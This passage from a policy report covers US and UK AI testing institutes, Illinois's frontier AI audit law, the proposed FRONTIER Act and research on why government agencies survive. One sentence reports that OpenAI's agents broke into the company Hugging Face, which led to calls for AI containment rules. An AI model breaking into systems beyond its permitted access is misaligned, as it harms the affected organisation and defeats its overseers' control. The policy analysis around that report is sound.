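On the day of the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in documents other than statutes. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) gives the order's title as "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". For now, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one. NIST edited its page on the subject, now called *Super intelligence*, the day after the signing. The center's third name probably also comes from the order.

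Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, so its report is due in early 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a remit that includes banking, energy, farming, biosecurity and the water supply. The most consequential question in its reported charter is whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Biden's order had imposed a different kind of reporting duty, which Trump revoked.

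The presidential task force can recommend such a duty but cannot impose it, because it works within the powers its members already have. After 120 days, its mandate could be extended or its work moved elsewhere. A later president could disband it without asking Congress. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, objected that it lacked a durable strategy with congressional authorisation. That is true, though a task force with a short deadline does not need such a strategy to produce a useful report. The effect of its recommendations depends on what Trump does with them.

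### The British institute

Britain's institute began in much the same way. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a £100 million taskforce on the most capable models. That November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, in the same week that the Biden administration announced its own. The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and, like the American one, had no statute establishing it.

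Labour won the general election of July 2024 and kept the UK institute. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to focus on cyberattacks, crime, and chemical and biological weapons, and to leave aside bias and freedom of speech. Lutnick renamed the US institute in June. Both governments, despite their very different politics, removed "safety" from the name and narrowed the mission in a similar direction.

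The American and British offices differ more in money and output. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, which implies roughly $80 million a year for Britain. Since the American economy is about eight times as large, Britain spends more than sixty times as much relative to national income. The British institute has used the money to build Inspect, a testing tool that anyone can use for free, and in December 2025 it published a report on trends across two years of model testing.

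### Statute, money and party

The lack of a statute made both institutes easy to change, but it cannot explain why they fared so differently. A statute might have given the American center's director a fixed term, but this might have had little effect after the Supreme Court's rulings on dismissal. Requiring the center to publish a summary of every test would have been more useful. Even an office with a strong statute can lose much of its activity, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did.

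A less visible legal difference, in how well senior officials are protected from dismissal, may have mattered more. Britain's senior civil servants normally stay in their posts when the government changes, and there are strong rules and conventions against ministers removing them for political reasons. The White House was able to remove the US institute's director within days.

Money matters too, but the shortage began before Trump returned to office. In 2024, under Biden, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute, about what the center has now. The founders left it so small that losing a few people could disrupt it. Moving three senior officials to the White House would barely affect a large inspectorate, but three officials may be most of the leadership in an office this size.

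Sunak had made AI safety a personal project and Labour also wanted an institute, while American Republicans campaigned against Biden's order. But party politics explains the events of 2025 better than those of 2026. The Trump administration kept the center for more than a year and let it sign up more companies. It tightened its control only when AI models became a security concern and several officials wanted to be in charge of the tests. The center lost much of its independence because the government had come to value its work more.

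Two countries are too few to separate these causes. They also differ in that most of the leading developers are American, so a critical report from the British institute does less harm to its own government's industrial policy.

The center has some defenders. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money and support, and a government tester gives developers a single point of contact in Washington. But OpenAI is one of the companies the center tests, and the center depends on such companies for access to their models. Their support is less reassuring because they could withdraw it after a bad report.

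Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that they will ask how being renamed twice has changed the center's mission, and how losing leaders and staff has affected its capacity and independence. Hearings could reveal what the center has tested since June and who decided to withhold the results. Creating a permanent office with a duty to publish would require legislation, such as the proposed FRONTIER Act, which would add a new Under Secretary. Trump could veto such a bill.

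## AI audit laws in the US states and the proposed federal law

The White House accord of September 2026 left outside audits voluntary, but Illinois has become the first state to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. No auditor has to start before January 2028, so opponents have more than a year to amend the requirement, challenge it in court or persuade Congress to override it.

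### Two laws that lost their stricter parts

An earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act contained an audit clause, but the final law has none. The law firm Cooley notes that neither the amended RAISE Act nor California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires an independent audit of a developer's compliance. Both laws require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, so the public still depends on the companies' own accounts.

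Opponents of an audit clause can remove it from a bill fairly easily, because no auditors have contracts to lose yet and there are no published reports for anyone to rely on.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan, not with frontier models. The state delayed the act, and then Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged it in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state rewrote the act before any court had ruled. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

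The lawsuits may have hastened the rewrite, but they can't fully explain it, because Colorado's law had been delayed before they were filed and its legislators were already unsure about what they had passed.

### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in early July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), California and New York had already imposed transparency and reporting duties, and the yearly audit is the significant addition. The details here come from the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed version of the act, the text that the first chamber passed. Law firms' summaries of the signed act match it on the main points.

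The audit duty applies to a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each such company must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The framework must also cover models used only internally.

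The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with these duties, describes any material departures and assesses its internal controls. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above 60. The auditor would ask for the test records and the date of the release decision. If the company released a model a week before testing it, she would report a departure. She would have little basis for objecting to the threshold itself, even if 60 was recklessly high, because the law lets the company set its own thresholds.

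In Illinois, the company chooses and pays the auditor. The state has no equivalent of England's Audit Commission to choose the auditor for it. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety but does not need a licence.

Auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. For security reasons, the company can require them to read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Officials who ask for access also get a redacted version. But another clause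 exempts unredacted audit reports held by those officials from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected them to obtain some.

The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. From then on, a large frontier developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a statement of its ownership and contacts and paid a fee. Each company's fee covers a share of the emergency agency's estimated cost of administering the act and of any earlier shortfall. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start on January 1, 2028. A company that first crosses the revenue threshold after that date has 90 days to hire an auditor.

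Only the attorney general can sue over a missing audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and it would have little effect on the largest developers. The prospect of a published report describing broken promises probably gives them a stronger reason to comply.

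The Illinois act also reserves AI regulation to the state, so Chicago could not add a stricter audit of its own, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. However, the state's emergency agency can designate a federal law that requires equivalent incident reports and independent audits, and a developer that complies with that law then counts as complying with the Illinois act.

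### Federal pressure without a federal law

Congress has so far declined to override the states. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, President Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes (quoted in Jung, 2026). In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, argues that preemption will need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

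On December 11, 2025, Trump tried to curb state AI laws without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge those laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

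On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to invite comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Under implied preemption, a state law that conflicts with federal law gives way even though Congress never expressly displaced it. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Its president, Alan Butler, had made the same objection to the executive order, arguing that a president cannot "eliminate" state laws. The objection is strong because neither an executive order nor a policy statement is a statute. The government can still sue a state, but a judge has to find that the state's law conflicts with a law Congress passed.

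Political pressure may have been more effective than these legal theories. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill to require large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, a White House office told the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state Senate. Fiefia then unseated a Republican state senator in the June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, so his support for AI rules evidently did him little harm with Republican voters.

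States with Democratic governors were harder to dissuade from regulating AI. Pritzker signed the Illinois audit law about five days after the FTC's vote, and Ned Lamont of Connecticut signed a broad AI law even though a technology trade association had asked him to veto it.

### Two kinds of federal review

The main federal proposal began as a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on June 4, 2026. The 269-page draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026). Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter opposing the preemption. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then reworked the parts on frontier models and introduced them on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce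 Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two reviews. One is a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois. The other applies only to the largest developers, which would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether their safety measures are good enough. The table compares both reviews in the July bill with the Illinois audit.

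| | Illinois audit | Federal compliance audit | Federal IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers covered | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
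| Main question | Did the company follow the law and its own framework? | Did the company follow its own framework? | Are its framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Licence for the examiner | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

The federal compliance audit would have a firmer basis than the Illinois one, because the government would set minimum requirements for every framework. Auditors could also question staff and examine systems, but they would still be checking whether the company did what it said it would do.

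An IVO would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of both. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage, the expected loss would be $500 million a year. The model would easily pass a simple comparison of averages if it brought its users $20 billion in benefits. A very useful model could therefore meet the standard despite a considerable risk. Estimating the probability would be the hardest part, because there is no long record of similar accidents.

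The IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say what it will fix, and the IVO another seven to say whether those fixes are enough. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report again within a week. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development or use. A provisional suspension would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals only on new findings. The bill also protects developers by barring every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

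An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This immunity gives IVOs less reason to be careful, but few organisations might take on the work without it. The bill's sponsors evidently worry that there will be too few IVOs, because the Government Accountability Office would have to report every year on their number and their independence from the industry.

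A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the IVOs. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official, and the bill provides no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules but no deadline for granting a licence. The largest developers' duty to hire an IVO would begin up to a year after the first suitable one is licensed. If none were ever licensed, the duty would never begin, much as the trigger for Medicare's payment board to act was never met.

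The Under Secretary could also use regulation to raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, which would release some companies from the act, but could not lower them to bring in smaller ones. Developers' fees would cover only the cost of the federal register, whereas the Illinois fees pay for running the state's whole act.

### From a ceiling to a floor

Section 9 of the July bill would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, third-party audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still protect children, regulate the businesses that use AI, enforce general laws and set rules for their own purchases. Their attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers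 for breaking the federal law.

The July bar was much narrower than the June draft's freeze, but it had no end date, while the freeze would have ended after three years. The narrowing won over some critics. Rep. Lori Trahan's office reports that Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, came to support the bill after the change. In a release copied by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", while noting flaws he wanted fixed.

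Because the federal bill's bar on state duties covered any AI developer, it would also have left gaps in auditing. For example, Illinois would require an audit of a company that earned $600 million last year but has spent only $800 million on AI in three years. The federal bill would not have required one, because the company's spending is below $1 billion, but would have stopped Illinois from doing so. Timing could have created another gap. If the bill had become law in June 2027, developers would have had until June 2028 to hire their first federal auditor. The section on state laws has no later starting date of its own, so Illinois would presumably have been unable to enforce its audit duty from January 2028.

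In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Democratic sponsors, pressed for a committee vote in September. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that he also wanted new language on containing AI systems, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting. Developers would face disclosure and audit duties when they use AI to build new models with little human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

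By late November she had not released the full text, and much depends on how it defines "more protective". The Illinois law covers some companies that the July bill leaves out but has no equivalent of the IVO assessment. If a court compared the two laws as a whole, it might find the federal one stronger and set the Illinois audit aside. If it compared them duty by duty and company by company, the Illinois audit could continue for developers that the federal law does not cover.

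### The case for one national standard

The argument for preemption is stronger for frontier models than for most uses of AI. A developer trains a model once and offers it in every state, and a catastrophe would cross state borders. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. If several states required separate audits of the same framework, companies would have to pay for each one, and auditors would compete for the same few experts.

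Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said at a December 1 panel discussion that the aim is a consistent national approach and that preemption is not an objective in itself (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He warned that states could define AI products differently, and that smaller businesses might withdraw from states where complying is too difficult. He also pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do so.

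These complaints are fair for AI legislation in general but apply less well to the frontier laws, which spare small companies the heaviest duties. The California, New York and Illinois laws also share most of their definitions, and the Illinois equivalence clause would let a developer avoid a duplicate audit once a similar federal one existed. However, the state laws may diverge. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

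CCIA also estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it does not show what a yearly audit of a few large developers would cost.

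Developers have another reason to be wary of audits, whether state or federal law requires them. Cooley warns its clients that an audit report could guide regulators' investigations and that its findings could be used as evidence against the company in court. But an audit could also reassure customers and investors, and reveal weaknesses before they cause harm.

Butler responds to the demand for uniformity by arguing that Congress should match the strongest protections in state law. Courts could then resolve direct conflicts between state and federal rules in the ordinary way. Companies would have a common standard in practice if the federal law were strong enough that states saw little need to add to it.

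### What the 2026 election changed

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. From January the Democrats will choose which bills reach the floor, so a strict federal ceiling on state audit laws has little chance without substantial Democratic support. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidate.

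Even if every Democrat in the Senate supported a federal audit law, it would need four Republican votes to reach the usual 60. Trump could still veto it. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including at least 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. Trump has asked for a single federal standard, and a law that set only a minimum and left stricter state laws in force would not provide one.

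Obernolte's support may therefore matter more than the size of the Democratic majority suggests. A bill written by Trahan alone could pass the House easily and then fail in the Senate or be vetoed. The sponsors will have to reintroduce their bill in the new Congress. Some Democrats want a special committee on AI, but Semafor reported that several incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions.

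The same obstacles protect the Illinois law from Congress. Its supporters can block a bill to override it if they control either house. However, the election did not end Executive Order 14365, and the task force can still sue Illinois before the first audit is due.

State legislatures may act sooner. The Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. They also won the attorney general's office in five states, including Texas and Ohio. Fiefia, who was elected to the Utah Senate, plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session.

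## What separates the bodies that lasted from those that did not

The Illinois law cannot help explain why some inspection bodies last, because no auditor has yet started work under it. The table below compares the other cases. Its last column separates law, organisation, function and activity.

| Body or programme | Legal basis | Source of money | Main defenders | Route of attack | What remained |
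|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Price Administration | Statute with an expiry date | Annual budget | President Truman; tenants, for rent control | Amendments at renewal, then a fixed end date | Rent control, under other offices |
| Chile's price office | Decree law | State budget, and at first its own fines | Governments that found a use for it | Idleness, then loss of powers one by one | Organisation, as a consumer service |
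| English Audit Commission | Statute | Audit fees | Few | Outsourcing, then repeal | Audit duty and function, split among several bodies; activity fell far behind |
| Medicare payment board | Statute | Sum set in the act, which Congress kept cancelling | Very few | No money, no members, then repeal | Nothing |
| Medicare drug negotiation | Statute | Agency that runs Medicare | Democrats; President Trump | Exemptions for some drugs | All four, with a narrower scope |
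| US consumer finance bureau | Statute | Federal Reserve | Staff union; Democrats | Stop-work order, departures, lower funding cap | Law and a smaller organisation; much less activity |
| US accounting oversight board | Statute | Fees on companies and brokers | Democrats, helped by a Senate budget rule | House vote to abolish it, then new leaders and a smaller budget | All four, with priorities under review |
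| Mexico's education evaluator | Constitution | State budget | No organised group | Constitutional amendment | A successor with a different job, until 2024 |
| Mexico's transparency institute | Constitution | State budget | Journalists; free-expression groups | Vacancies, then constitutional amendment | Function, inside the government; far fewer appeals |
| US AI testing office | Executive decision | Annual budget | OpenAI; some members of Congress | Loss of leaders, White House control | Organisation and testing; few published results |
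| British AI testing institute | Executive decision | Its department's budget | Governments of both main parties | New name, narrower mission | Organisation, function and activity |

Both constitutional bodies in the table are gone and both offices without a statute are still open, which is almost the reverse of what their legal protection would suggest. But these cases were selected because something notable happened to them, and four of the eleven involve the same Trump administration. Larger samples also include agencies that nobody fought over.

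### Measuring the risk of closure

Researchers who study agency survival usually work with a hazard rate, which is the share of the agencies open at the start of a year that close during it. Suppose a government creates 100 agencies and ten close in the first year, giving a hazard rate of 10 per cent. If nine of the remaining 90 close in the second year, the rate is still 10 per cent. At that rate, about 35 of the original 100 would be open after ten years, compared with about 11 at a rate of 20 per cent.

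A hazard ratio compares the rates at which two groups of agencies close. If agencies with a hostile president close at 20 per cent a year and otherwise similar agencies at 10 per cent, the ratio is 2. Studies using this method can also include agencies that are still open when the data end. An agency founded in 1995 adds two years of survival to a study that stops in 1997, without any guess about when it will close.

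### Counting deaths in Washington

The first large count of government agencies understated how often they close. Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, studied 421 units of US executive departments that existed in 1923, in 1973 or in both years. He found that 27 had closed, about 15 per cent of the 1923 group, and concluded that agencies tend to survive, though they opened and closed in spurts. But the agencies that joined the sample because they existed in 1973 could not have counted as closures, and the sample left out any agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973.

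Lewis avoided this bias by tracking agencies from their creation. He listed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59 per cent, the figure given in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article, but the article's abstract and text both give 62 per cent. Two years later, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) reported 250 deaths among 423 agencies, again 59 per cent. Both of Lewis's articles say that 38 per cent of the agencies survived, which is consistent with 62 per cent but not with the counts. The error is small, but 59 per cent is the more accurate figure.

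Even the 59 per cent figure depends on Lewis's broad definition of death, which includes some agencies whose staff continued part of their work under a new name. The federal government closed four narcotics agencies when it created the Drug Enforcement Administration, which adds four deaths to the count even though the government was increasing its commitment to drug enforcement. Lewis notes that a new or existing agency took over the work in almost every termination. The share of functions that ended must therefore be far below 59 per cent, but he did not measure it.

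An agency was about 67 per cent more likely to end in a given year if the president was from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency as when control was divided. A change of majority in the House alone made little difference.

Agencies faced the greatest risk when full control switched from one party to the other. Lewis gives the combined increase in risk as 236 per cent, apparently by adding the separate percentages. But the effects multiply in this type of model, so his coefficients imply nearly five times the risk faced by an agency under divided government when neither the presidency nor the House majority has changed party.

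War increased the risk that an agency would be abolished even more than an unfriendly president did, because presidents reorganised agencies to mobilise the country. Many of the abolitions in the data therefore had nothing to do with hostility to the agency.

### Insulation, age and deficits

Agencies based on a statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those based on executive action. In his later article, Lewis also tested specific kinds of insulation and estimated each agency's chance of lasting fifty years. The chance was close to 60 per cent for agencies whose budget requests bypassed the normal review by the president's budget office, against 20 per cent for others. Fixed terms for an agency's leaders raised it from about 25 to 35 per cent. Limits on how many board members could come from one party more than doubled it. An agency with a single head was about three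 times as likely to last fifty years as a board or commission without such protections.

These estimates rest on only 39 agencies that bypassed budget review, 59 with fixed terms and 23 with a party-balance rule. The evidence was weakest for fixed terms. The data cover only 52 years, so a fifty-year survival rate is largely an extrapolation. The Supreme Court has since removed much of the protection from dismissal that often came with a fixed term.

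Lewis thinks insulation from the president works mainly by keeping an agency's decisions acceptable to Congress. Presidents differ sharply in what they want, while the views of the middle of Congress change slowly. An agency that the president cannot easily redirect therefore stays closer to what most legislators want, and they have less reason to end it. This would explain why fixed terms might help even though they do little to make abolition harder. But Lewis had no measure of what agencies decided, so he had to assume that insulation kept their decisions acceptable to Congress.

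A simpler explanation is that powerful supporters at an agency's founding may secure it both strong insulation and a long life, in which case their support explains much of its survival. Lewis controlled for divided government at the founding and for whether the agency was a regulator, and his results held. He acknowledged, though, that the ideal control would be the strength of an agency's outside support, which he could not measure. Founders also tend to insulate agencies most heavily when they expect to lose power, which biases the results in the opposite direction. The relative size of the two biases is unknown.

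An agency's age also affects its survival. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that the risk of closure is low at first, rises for some years and then falls. Earlier researchers had assumed that it was highest at the start and fell every year as the agency gained supporters. A politician cannot tell at the outset whether an agency will be any good, and she learns mostly from occasional visible failures, such as a scandal or a safety disaster. Because closing the agency is expensive and practically irreversible, she does better to wait until keeping it is clearly worse than closing it. Few agencies reach that point at once. The worst reach it after some years, and those that remain are mostly the better ones.

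An agency's risk of being ended should therefore rise and then fall. Among 398 agencies that were not meant to be temporary, of which 227 ended, the risk peaked at around five years, although the second year was statistically indistinguishable from the fifth. The pattern remained after Carpenter and Lewis allowed for changes of party, so the time a hostile party needs to win power does not seem to fully explain it.

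They also found that agencies were less likely to end when the federal deficit was large. Closing an agency costs money at first, for severance pay and for moving its work elsewhere, and politicians short of money have less to spend on buying off opponents. This result is less secure than the one about age, because it weakened when they accounted for the number of new agencies created each year and lost statistical significance in one of three models.

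The original design of agencies founded under President Roosevelt's New Deal in the 1930s affected their survival, but different design features mattered at different stages of an agency's life, and the capacity to adapt seemed as important as clever design. Among 142 independent federal agencies, however, those that adapted proactively faced a higher risk of termination.

### Why Britain looks different

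If Moe is right about parliamentary systems, agencies should be terminated more often in Britain than in the United States. Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, tested this on 723 public bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. They counted 420 terminations over 5,713 agency-years (one agency-year is one body observed for one year), or about 7 per cent a year. The same calculation on Lewis's American data gives just under 4 per cent.

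Part of the gap comes from definitions. The British count treats mergers and splits as deaths. It also includes advisory bodies, which make up nearly half the observations and which Lewis left out.

Partisan change, surprisingly, seemed to make no difference to whether a body survived. Greasley and Hanretty placed each government on a left-right scale using the content of its budget speeches, then measured how far the government of the day had moved from the one that founded each body. The hazard ratio was 1.001, or practically no effect, with a margin of error from roughly 11 per cent less risk to 12 per cent more for a typical increase in distance. But right-wing governments closed more bodies than left-wing ones at ordinary levels of public debt, regardless of who had founded them.

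Greasley and Hanretty suggest three reasons for the contrast with the United States. British governments may not build their own politics into new bodies as American ones do, so their successors have less to undo. Each party may leave the other's bodies in place because it expects the other to retaliate, as in de Figueiredo's model. Or the bodies may follow a new government's wishes closely enough that it would gain little by abolishing them.

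The last suggestion fits the British AI institute, which accepted a new name and a narrower mission under Labour, but it fits the Audit Commission badly, because ministers announced that they would abolish it two months after stopping the assessments they disliked.

Another possible reason is that power passed from one British party to the other only once between 1985 and 2008, when Labour won in 1997, while the White House changed party six times in the period Lewis covers. Most of the change in the British scores must therefore come from shifts within a party's time in office, which are a poor substitute for a change of political control. The data also stop two years before the coalition came to power. The result is good evidence that British governments did not routinely abolish their predecessors' bodies, but weaker evidence about what happens when a new government targets a particular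 body.

Regulators tended to last longer in both countries. In the American data, a regulatory agency had about a 48 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, against 25 per cent for other agencies. In Britain, regulators faced about half the yearly risk of termination faced by bodies that represented consumers or other groups. Greasley and Hanretty's explanation is that investors want to know the rules will last, and that abolishing a regulator makes a government's other promises less believable. They classified the bodies by hand and, working separately, at first agreed on only 76 per cent of them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

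### Legal form and money

The American finding on statutes fits the two financial inspectorates well. Both kept their legal powers because their opponents could not get 60 votes in the Senate. But legal protection does almost nothing against a government with enough votes to remove it. The Medicare payment board's statute had special rules against repeal, and 71 senators still voted for the package that ended the board. Mexico's transparency institute had the strongest legal protection in the table and lost it once a single coalition held two-thirds of each chamber.

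The two AI testing offices are the clearest exceptions because both survived a change of political control without a statute. Their new governments could easily have closed them but did not want to. The consumer finance bureau is a different kind of exception. Its statute kept it in existence, but its director could still decline to send out examiners.

In the fifty-year estimates, independent funding appeared to help agencies survive even more than a statute did. But more than half of the agencies that bypassed budget review were government corporations, such as Amtrak, the passenger railway. Because these corporations also have customers, their long lives are a poor guide to how separate funding would affect an inspectorate.

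The evidence that independent funding protects a body is mixed. Congress repeatedly cancelled the Medicare payment board's money, while the fee-funded accounting board has kept nine-tenths of its budget. But the Audit Commission was also funded by fees and was still abolished. Independent funding is also of little use when the person entitled to request the money does not want it, as happened at the consumer finance bureau. The British AI institute has done well on ordinary departmental funding.

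The deficit did not protect the Audit Commission, because the coalition presented its abolition as a saving. In the British data, high public debt raised the risk of abolition for bodies between three and seven years old but lowered it for younger and older ones. This pattern is odd enough to make any general rule about public finances and survival doubtful.

### Constituencies and investments

None of these statistical studies measures how strongly an agency's supporters would fight for it. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik argues that such support is central to whether a reform lasts after it becomes law. He argues that a reform lasts if it breaks up the old coalition of interests and leads firms and other groups to invest on the assumption that it will continue. After the United States deregulated its airlines, for instance, carriers rebuilt their routes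 and businesses around competition, and the agency that had set fares closed. The tax reform of 1986 removed many special exemptions but did not change the politics that had produced them, and Congress gradually added new ones.

Moe and Caldwell reach a similar conclusion about two-party parliamentary systems. According to Lewis, they expect founders in these systems to deliver benefits early, spread them widely and help the beneficiaries organise.

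Several cases suggest that a body or its programme is more likely to last when people with a stake in it can defend it. Mexico's education evaluator had organised opponents but no organised supporters, and it was the first of the Mexican bodies to be abolished. American tenants had much to lose from the end of rent control, which outlasted the office that ran it. The consumer finance bureau's employees had a union that could sue to stop the mass dismissals.

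Chile's price office is the hardest case to explain by organised support. Business organisations fought it for decades and no comparable group defended it, yet it survived successive hostile governments. The American price office had volunteers in towns across the country, but they did not save it. Medicare drug negotiation has kept its main powers through a change of president, although it has powerful opponents and most patients gain little from it. OpenAI's support for the American AI testing office has not restored the office's freedom to publish.

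Patashnik's argument also applies to the dismantling of an inspection body, because people adjust to that too. The Audit Commission's auditors moved to private firms and many of the consumer finance bureau's staff have left, which makes the work more expensive to restore, whatever each body's legal status.

### Age and visible benefits

Some of the failures are consistent with risk peaking at about five years. Congress ended the American price office five years after giving it a statute. Mexico's education evaluator lasted six years after gaining constitutional autonomy, and the Medicare payment board lasted eight years, though only on paper.

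The Audit Commission was 27 years old when ministers announced they would abolish it. The raw American figures have a second bump at 28 years, but it rests on few agencies and the match is surely a coincidence. A more serious problem is that the learning model assumes politicians react to an agency's failures. Politicians could have learned little from a payment board that never met, and some of the complaints against the Audit Commission were about work that ministers had required.

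Visible benefits help to explain why Medicare's drug negotiations outlasted its payment board, but they do not explain every case. The Audit Commission had a long record of finished audits, and the consumer finance bureau had ordered refunds for particular groups of customers, which are among the most visible results an inspector can produce. The president could claim credit for a cheaper drug, but he had no comparable reason to claim credit for refunds that his own officials considered an abuse of power.

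This suggests that it matters whether the new government has a use for the body's work, which legal form, money and age do not show. Trump wanted lower drug prices. Successive Chilean presidents wanted to hold down the cost of food, or at least to have a few posts to give away. Labour wanted a British institute that tested AI models. In these three cases, there is separate evidence of what the government wanted. Without it, the explanation would be circular, because it would infer a body's usefulness from its survival.

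An inspector that relies on being useful to the government for protection can lose much of its independence, as the American AI testing office did. Usefulness could not protect Mexico's transparency institute, because its work inconvenienced the government that could abolish it.

### Agencies that survive only on paper

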